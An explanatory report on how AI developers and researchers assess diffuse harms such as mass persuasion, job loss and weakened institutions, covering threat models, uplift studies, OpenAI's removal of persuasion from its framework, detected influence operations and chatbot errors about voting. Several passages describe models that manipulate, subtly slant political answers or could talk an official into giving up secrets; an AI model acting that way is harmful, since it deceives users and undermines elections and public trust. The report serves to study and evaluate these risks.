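# Assessing diffuse harms from AI: persuasion, economic disruption and weakened institutions

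## How dangerous capability tests are derived, and which harms are diffuse

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through work on a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Most of these tests are based on a scenario for how one particular disaster could happen. Such scenarios poorly describe other harms that people fear from AI, such as a slow shift in public opinion or a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, because these would build up from many small effects.

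### From a feared outcome to a test

The story has a technical name, the threat model: an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what now stands in the way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the document in which the company sets out extra protections for very capable models, describes how a threat model becomes a test. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then work out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to go down one of them. Spelled out in full, the derivation runs like this:

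1. Name the harmful outcome, and how large it has to be to count.
2. Name an actor, along with the skills, money, tools and access that actor already has.
3. List the steps between the actor and the outcome.
4. Find the bottleneck, a step so hard that easing it greatly raises the chance of the whole harm.
5. Build a task that shows whether the model eases the bottleneck.
6. Set a capability threshold, a level of ability that obliges the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back.

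The early choice of which harms count as severe excludes many harms from consideration before any testing begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

The choice of actor matters just as much. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs in place. A state laboratory has most of the rungs, while a lone amateur has few. A model that supplies one missing rung may be decisive for someone who lacks only that one but nearly useless to someone who lacks six. The actor also determines how hard evaluators should push the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release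 Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a test for a basic attacker might try only prompts that bypass the model's refusals, while a test for an expert could include retraining the model and building software around it.

Why look for a bottleneck at all? The reason is arithmetic. If an attack works only when every step works, its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build a full risk estimate on this. In its simplest form, for deliberate misuse:

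expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × damage per success

Here each p is the chance of getting through one step, given success in the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps, four with an 80% chance of success and the fifth with a 1% chance. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.4% of the time. Raising one of the easy steps to 90% barely changes that, but raising the hard step to 20% increases it to about 8%. So evaluators concentrate on the hard step. The formula also covers a model that lets more people try, or lets each of them try more often, without making the hard step easier.

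The test task should resemble the hard step as closely as safety and cost allow. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes starting from the hardest test anyone could run in principle, which he calls a limit eval. In one of his examples, an amateur guided by the model from start to finish attempts a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators can then design cheaper tests such that a model's failure on them is strong evidence that it would also fail the limit eval.

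### A cyber example

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked through most of this procedure in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Suppose the feared outcome is that criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and the actor is a small group with ordinary programming skills. Security specialists divide such an attack into seven stages: researching the target, preparing malicious software, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing the software, keeping in contact with it, and doing the damage.

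To find the hard stages of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues used detailed records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They also analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack to study. Discovering an unreported flaw can take an expert months, so it is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck.

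Rodriguez and colleagues then took 50 exercises from an outside firm's unpublished collection, each aimed at one or more bottleneck skills. In each exercise the model had to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system, using at most 30 commands. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was about 6% on exploiting flaws and 40% on tasks such as evading detection. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough abilities. Besides success rates, they wanted such tests to measure how much time the model saves, how much expertise the attacker still needs, and whether the model can repeat the job across many targets.

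OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. One way to reach the higher one, "Critical", is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and that this called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders can follow the reasoning from outcome to threshold and dispute each step, even if they disagree with where the threshold is set.

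### Counterfactuals, uplift and proxies

Every dangerous capability test compares what happens with the AI system to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. A model adds little if it explains something any search engine would have found. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the tools already available.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

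U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

The people without the model keep their search engines and manuals, because otherwise the researchers would measure the value of having any help at all. A U of 1 means the model added nothing, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people alone score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning in itself, because the model has enabled something the actor could not do before. They also want a third arm in which the model works alone, to catch cases where the human merely passes on its output.

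A model's assessed risk depends on which counterfactual the evaluator picks. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a baseline without generative AI. A developer could also compare a new model with rival models already on the market. This would measure its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, including other models. A model that looks alarming compared with 2021 tools can look harmless by this measure.

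Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the model at the same time, so they run experiments that randomly assign people to use the model or to join a control group that does not. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and the model probably caused any large enough difference afterwards. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a manipulation experiment of this kind. Researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, one with explicit steering and one without. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. The difference between the AI groups and the comparison group measures the model's efficacy, which is how far it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. The model's propensity is how often it attempts manipulative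 tactics, whether or not they work.

Results of this kind usually come in percentage points. If 48% of a control group support a measure and 51% of the people who talked with a model do (the numbers are invented), the effect is three percentage points. It is also a relative increase of about 6%, and readers often confuse the two. An effect this small is hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about half the time. With 10,000 in each, chance would almost never produce a gap of three. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning studies around the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give an uplift ratio (U) of 5 as their example. The move from 48% to 51% is a ratio of 1.06.

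Researchers often cannot measure a harm directly, because no one may build a weapon to see whether a model helped. They measure a proxy instead, something that stands in for the harm. Proxies can mislead, and two biology studies that CSIS describes used sensible ones but got different results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did multistage work in a real laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a proxy predicts performance on similar, safe tasks. They propose a modest threshold, that the proxy account for more than a quarter of the variation.

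### What makes a harm diffuse

A diffuse harm is made up of many small effects across a population. No single event or step produces most of it, and removing any one contribution hardly changes the total. A harm's size doesn't determine whether it is diffuse. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, but it would not be diffuse, because it would trace back to one release by one actor, and blocking the production step would prevent all of it.

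Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the phrase "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and that some AI risks have no clear one. Chin also distinguishes linear pathways from non-linear ones, which have feedback loops and cascades, and first-order effects from the second-order effects that follow from them. In Chin's example, mass unemployment through automation is the first-order effect and the political instability it provokes is the second-order one. Diffuse harms often involve non-linear pathways and second-order effects, but some are simpler. If slightly bad advice costs a million people a few dollars each, the harm is diffuse but the pathway is linear.

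Three cases come up most often. The scenes below are invented to give each one a shape.

Among diffuse harms, mass persuasion and manipulation are the closest to existing tests. Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. For example, several million undecided voters might ask a chatbot about the candidates in the final month of an election. Its answers might slightly favour one candidate, by describing that candidate more warmly or bringing up an old scandal only for the other. Most voters would not be swayed, but a few in every hundred would, and no single conversation would seem improper.

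Economic disruption can result from many individually sensible decisions. An insurance firm that used to hire twelve trainees a year to handle claims might now hire nine, because software drafts the routine letters. It has dismissed no one, but if several thousand other firms do the same, school leavers will find it harder to get into office work. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on language models, counts job displacement, market concentration and the faster obsolescence of skills as economic disruption. It also reports a scenario with net job creation, which depends on heavy training subsidies and on policy that steers AI towards assisting workers. It is therefore disputed whether the overall effect would be harmful, which is rarely in doubt for a cyberattack.

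Weakened institutions are the hardest of the three harms to picture, partly because people notice institutions only when they fail. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of public perceptions, describes the loss of institutional trust as an erosion of trust in public institutions together with weakened checks and balances. Imagine a town council that asks residents about a new road and receives 6,000 letters instead of the usual 200. All are fluent and different, and many were generated for people who have never been to the town. The clerks cannot sort them before the deadline, and the councillors learn to ignore letters, including the real ones. Every letter was legal, and the council could have handled any one of them on its own.

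### One person and a whole population

The harm in each of these scenes is an effect on a population. An experiment with a control group measures an effect on individuals, and multiplying that effect by the number of people isn't enough to estimate the harm.

Part of the difference is reach, the share of the population exposed to the influence. If a conversation shifts support by three points among those who have it, and one adult in ten has it, the shift across all adults is 0.3 points, provided that nothing else changes (these figures are also invented). Usually other things do change, as people who have changed their minds talk to their friends and the opposing campaign buys the same software. The same average can also result from very different changes. A three-point rise on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by three points, or that 6% of people moved by fifty and the rest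 didn't move. Similarly, an experiment on work may find that a clerk with a model finishes a task in half the time, but that alone does not settle whether the firm will employ fewer clerks or take on more business.

The result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is striking, but it settles little about the consequences for society. The paper is far more tentative about these because they depend on who gets access to the most persuasive systems, whom they target, and what safeguards or other frictions get in the way. Whether the benefits appear depends on what AI persuasion displaces, which could be a misleading leaflet or a conversation with a well-informed neighbour. CSIS similarly notes that a model can produce propaganda in bulk, but political influence still requires an audience.

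### Better threat models or other methods

Better threat models might be able to deal with diffuse harms, or these harms may need other methods. Some people have tried improving the threat models. Karnofsky proposes a threshold for persuasion that keeps the usual template. The actor is a professional campaigner, the constraint is money, and a model crosses the threshold if it dramatically increases the number of people who change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent. Google also has a capability level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

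Others doubt that the template applies so widely. OpenAI left persuasion out of its 2025 framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats misinformation as a serious risk, but one that may not justify halting development or release as other dangerous capabilities would. Murray and colleagues designed their step-by-step method to cover harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, but they do not claim that it covers "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market.

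The alternatives include large experiments on individuals, simulated populations, measurements of how institutions cope, and monitoring after release, with rules that change as the evidence comes in. The right approach may differ for persuasion, economic disruption and weakened institutions. Persuasion at least sometimes has a campaigner behind it, with a budget and a goal, whereas several thousand firms can each hire three fewer trainees without anyone planning the overall drop.

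## Why diffuse harms do not fit the template

A cyberattack suits the usual way of building a test because it has an attacker, a sequence of steps and at least one very hard step. Mass persuasion, economic disruption and weakened institutions each tend to lack some of these features. The lack of a very hard step matters most.

### Products and sums

Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.5 (all the numbers under this heading are invented). Multiplying these gives the attack a 0.25% chance of success. A model that raises the third chance from 0.02 to 0.2 makes success ten times as likely, at 2.5%, while a model that raises one of the other chances from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it only 1.2 times as likely, at 0.3%.

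Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the result, so the formula gives the hard step no extra weight. The hard step has more room to improve, because a chance of 0.02 can grow fifty-fold while a chance of 0.5 can at most double. A defender can choose any step, because blocking one completely brings the total to zero.

Suppose the harm is the sum of twenty equal contributions, such as twenty industries that each hire fewer school leavers. Removing or doubling one contribution changes the total by only 5%, and one would have to grow to 21 times its size to double the total. An evaluator who showed that a model made one contribution much worse would therefore have learned little about the total.

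A plain sum is a simplification, because contributions can make one another worse. If harm grew with the square of the number of contributions, removing one of the twenty would cut it by almost 10%. That is about twice the cut under a plain sum, but still far too small to make any one contribution a bottleneck. Contributions also vary in size, and an industry that accounted for 60% of the lost jobs would warrant a separate test.

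Routes to a harm can also substitute for one another. If a false rumour can reach a town by four independent routes, each of which works half the time, it arrives about 94% of the time. Closing one route only lowers this to about 88%.

### Actors and thresholds

The template also needs an actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts focused too much on the last link in a causal chain, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. They proposed also considering structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely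 or not at all, and this helped spread a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

We can test whether a risk is structural by asking how much of it would remain if one agent behaved differently. If a would-be bomber gives up, most of the risk of that bombing disappears. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect a structural risk to stay about the same when one agent changes course. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The insurance firm that hires nine trainees instead of twelve is an example. If its managers went back to twelve, rivals with lower costs could undercut them, and total hiring across the industry would barely change.

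*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses much the same test to define a structural risk as a harm that arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented. The paper leaves such risks out of its safety plan because each often needs its own remedy, which may be a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates "systemic risks", which come from widespread deployment, from misuse and malfunction.

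In practice, accidents and misuse can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash although it had detected the victim in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would look bad beside competitors' cars. Mass persuasion can similarly combine misuse with competitive pressure if one campaign misuses a model and its rivals then feel they have to do the same.

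A capability threshold needs a point at which something changes. OpenAI could choose one for cyberattacks because a model that breaks into many well-defended systems without human guidance can do something that earlier models couldn't. Persuasive ability seems to rise by degrees, with no obvious level at which a new kind of harm begins. Elections do have a sharp threshold, since a candidate with 50.1% of a two-way vote wins, but the shift in support needed to cross it depends on how close the contest is. A two-point shift can decide the result when the gap is one point but not when it is ten, so no fixed level of model ability corresponds to a changed result.

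### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Each of the three diffuse harms fails at least one of these criteria.

A risk counts as plausible only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI (the most capable models) to a severe harm. Persuasion, economic disruption and weakened institutions all meet this criterion, perhaps too easily, since it is simple to describe a pathway from chatbots to a distorted election or from automation to mass unemployment. But there are dozens of such pathways, and a test built around one of them leaves out the rest.

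A risk is measurable if evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasion partly meets this standard, because experiments can show how far a model changes people's minds, but it is doubtful that those results track political harm. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reports that language models already write disinformation about as persuasively as people do, yet judges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little impact on election results so far. Economic disruption has a similar problem, because how well a model does a task does not closely track how many people firms employ. It is hard to say what a pre-release test for weakened institutions would measure, since trust in a court is not a property of a model.

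Definitions matter most when assessing severity. Economic disruption could easily meet the financial half of OpenAI's threshold, which is hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year and labour receives about 60% of it, so a 2% fall in labour income would be about $360 billion a year. But some of that money would go to profits or lower prices, so people could disagree about how much of it was damage. A distorted election or a council that ignores its residents' letters has no obvious dollar value, and leads to deaths only indirectly.

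Experts using a broader scale of harm rated some diffuse risks much closer to weapons than OpenAI's choice of categories would suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The top level of harm covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments took no additional measures, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of reaching that level by 2030, the concentration of power 18%, and false information 12.8%. Even with practical, cost-effective measures, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. These are opinions, and different experts may have had quite different harms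 in mind.

A risk is net new if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the outcome at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same actor. Propaganda, layoffs and floods of form letters all existed in 2021, so the case for calling these harms net new rests on scale and cost. Persuasion plausibly qualifies if a model can hold millions of tailored conversations for very little money. The 6,000 letters to the town council plausibly qualify too, because one annoyed resident can now produce what a lobby could once have paid people to write. The argument about jobs is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. Comparing one new model with the tools of 2021 can't settle that forecast, because it concerns the technology as a whole.

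The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible remedy exists. All three harms usually build up too slowly to meet the first condition. Whether they can be remedied depends on who would have to do it. Governments can retrain workers or pay them benefits, and most democracies hold another election within a few years. Weakened institutions are harder to repair, because a society relies on its courts, legislatures and press to notice and repair damage, including damage to themselves. They may therefore come closest to being irremediable, though they may also be the hardest of the three harms to measure.

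### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was once in the framework. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and set four levels:

- **Low:** the model's output is as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
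- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone able to affect elections dramatically.
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. OpenAI based its scale for persuasion risk on the idea that strong persuasion was rare because it took a lot of human effort, and that a model could make persuasive content almost free to produce, up to the model's own level of skill.

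In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category because it considered persuasion a poor fit for the new criteria and largely a matter for society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion risks through rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for laws and technical standards that help people trace where media came from. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests it was the third.

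The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that the last criterion was the only technical ground for the exclusion. He accepted that there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he objected that people might not correct the harm from persuasion, because those who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to". He also complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover risks that it studies without fully tracking. More generally, he thought it hopeless to defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail beforehand.

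Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

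Much of this disagreement comes from putting two different dangers in one category. A model that slightly shifts millions of people is a diffuse risk, and the anonymous researcher has a point about that risk. A model at the old Critical level would pose a different danger, because someone could use it to talk an official into giving up a secret. That scenario has an actor, a target and a hard step, and evaluators could test for it much as they test for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for this case. OpenAI kept part of it in a research category on long-range autonomy, which includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information. OpenAI also brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in 2026 to meet legal requirements.

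### How small harms might add up

Several writers have tried to explain how small harms from AI could add up to a very large harm. Their accounts mostly concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That is much more severe than a distorted election, but the same mechanisms could operate on a smaller scale.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven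 cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, unstable markets crash, and people are too distrustful to cooperate on a recovery. An evaluator using the standard template would test whether a model could help attack a power grid. This might catch the trigger, but the society would remain fragile, and another shock could have a similar effect.

Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. The comparison works better for causes than for measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect wherever it comes from, so scientists can add emissions together, but fake videos, lost jobs and surveillance have no common unit. She also leaves the critical thresholds for later work. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects by arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring.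 The complexity does make better monitoring desirable, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would work.

Bales concentrates on how the harms interact. His threat model is a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. It consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their combined effect will be much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be a catastrophe. The harms compound mainly because society becomes less able to respond. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up money and attention. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on what is wrong. If Bales is right, adding up separate estimates for each harm will understate the total. He concedes that interactions can also help, for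 example when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he sets these cases aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. His argument is a good reason to study interactions, but it doesn't establish whether they make matters worse on balance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. If AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. This process needs no trigger, such as a sudden leap in a model's capabilities, and nobody has to intend it. Each firm or ministry only has to follow its own incentives. Ordinary statistics might even improve, with fast growth and falling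 crime, while people lose influence over what the economy and the state are for.

One objection is that these systems can check one another, so that a government could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state than citizens whose taxes fund it. They point to governments that rely on oil revenue and become less responsive to their people. The disagreement is about how much good government depends on the state needing its citizens. Oil states are suggestive evidence, but Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so institutions that are already strong may hold up.

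*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The criticism matters most for Kasirzadeh's scenario, since a society with failing markets and power grids might also struggle to build better AI. There is also little direct evidence for such scenarios yet. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), describes the agents' structural risks as mostly theoretical. AI is already affecting labour markets and the supply of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but these effects are far less severe than a collapse or a permanent loss of control.

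Chin concludes that much of the work of addressing a gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This is awkward for a developer, because deciding whether to release one model affects only a small part of that work.

### Bottlenecks that may exist after all

Some diffuse harms may have a hard step that the picture of twenty equal contributions hides. The number of people a campaign sways is a sum over individuals, but it is also a product:

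people swayed = population × reach × share swayed among those reached

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches 0.1% of ten million voters and sways 3% of those it reaches, or 300 people. Using a model that is twice as persuasive raises this to 600, while reaching 10% of voters raises it to 30,000. Reach is then a bottleneck, like the hard step of a cyberattack. The reasoning in OpenAI's 2023 framework supports the same conclusion. If models make persuasive content almost free, the limit becomes distribution or people's attention.

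Contributions that look separate can also have a common source. If 15 of 20 equally popular chatbots run on the same underlying model and share its political slant, the model's developer could remove up to three quarters of the effect with one change. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that part of the harm would not be structural. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted made a related comparison with social media, where individuals share the misinformation but the platforms are "the best point of intervention".

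These arguments apply better to some cases than others. A campaigner who has to find an audience is limited by reach, but that limit doesn't apply when a voter asks a chatbot about the candidates. It is also easy to confuse a good place to stop a harm with a hard step that a model makes easier. The town council could block most of the 6,000 letters by asking for proof of address, but no test of the model's writing would show whether the council had such a check. The fall in hiring has no obvious bottleneck of either kind, since thousands of firms decide separately. For problems of this kind, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose changing everyone's behaviour in a coordinated way, through shared norms, regulation or legal liability.

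## Deliberate campaigns and the combined effect of ordinary use

People sometimes intend the small effects that make up a diffuse harm, as when a government pays for thousands of comments under false names to move public opinion. A chatbot can also give a voter the wrong registration deadline without anyone intending it, and the same mistake repeated to enough voters could affect an election. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) similarly separates misuse by malicious actors from unintended consequences. The two need different measurements because investigators can look for the people behind a campaign, while ordinary use has no culprit and researchers have to sample it.

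### How developers find campaigns

OpenAI defines an influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. The content can be true (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, *Online Influence Campaigns*, 2025), so fact-checking won't find every campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which operators, probably in China, posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, linking to real news stories about power prices.

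A model's developer can see the operators' prompts, which a social media company cannot. One group of operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location, and asked ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to keep fake accounts from being detected. In a second group, one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI matched text from ChatGPT to public posts and banned both groups. Its cases mostly involve people prompting a chatbot by hand rather than coordinated swarms of AI accounts.

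Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had outlined nine influence cases from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and parts of Africa. The groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and pushed the same political view over a week. Anthropic said it might see such an operation "while the operation is still being built", before any social media company had posts to examine.

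A developer sees only what people do with its own models. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no developer can read the prompts. The published cases therefore cover only operators who were caught, and probably omit the most careful ones. OpenAI also has a stake in some of these cases, since it depends on data centres and one of the networks spread false claims about its products.

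### What the reported campaigns achieved

OpenAI grades a campaign's impact on the Breakout Scale, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The scale runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond those accounts. A Category Three campaign appears on several platforms, with some signs that real audiences picked up the material, and a Category Four campaign reaches mainstream media. The top categories are for material that celebrities amplify or that leads to concrete action, such as a change in policy.

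The "water army" campaign, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, was Category One. Most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. The campaign's operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical social media posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

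A campaign in Argentina scored higher with a smaller following. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest there, and its instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and that its posts typically received single-digit engagement. The campaign reached the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

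The grade therefore doesn't measure the size of an audience or whether anyone in it changed their mind. Follower counts are little better, since followers can be fake and real ones may already agree with the campaign. Measuring a campaign's effect on opinion would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, and none of these reports makes that comparison.

These campaigns could produce fluent text cheaply but mostly failed to find an audience. This fits the argument that reach is the bottleneck. It is weak evidence, though, because developers may have stopped some campaigns before they had time to grow.

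### Ordinary mistakes about voting

Reach matters less when voters consult a chatbot themselves. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online manipulation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, they compiled full answers from official sources.

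In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. About 6% were wrong, another 6% were out of date and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th instead of the 3rd. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, at 89%, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Muse Spark.

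De la Fuente and colleagues count only the wrong and outdated answers, 12% in all, as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. That figure looks low by their own grading rules, because they marked an answer as incomplete when its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

The models did much better on the leading questions, which were built around false or misleading claims, for example about voting by noncitizens or tampering with voting machines. In English, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. A model could therefore do well on a test of resistance to false election claims and still give voters the wrong election date.

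There are good reasons not to multiply the 12% by the number of American voters. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies, where mistakes are more likely, and asked each question only once. They accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. Other tests found very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which almost 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports error rates as high as 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. These rates are not comparable, because a long voter guide has more room for mistakes than a short answer about a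 deadline. In addition, a wrong answer does damage only if the voter acts on it without checking.

### Errors and slants

The combined effect of errors depends on whether they affect one party's supporters more than the other's. If both parties' supporters are equally likely to get wrong deadlines, some people lose their vote but the winner probably stays the same. However, the errors may be uneven. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were wrong or outdated, compared with 12% in English. Spanish-speaking voters would therefore get worse information even though no one set out to mislead them.

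A political slant can also arise without anyone planning it. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a team that asked a dozen leading models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that a single test before release could miss a slant that appears later.

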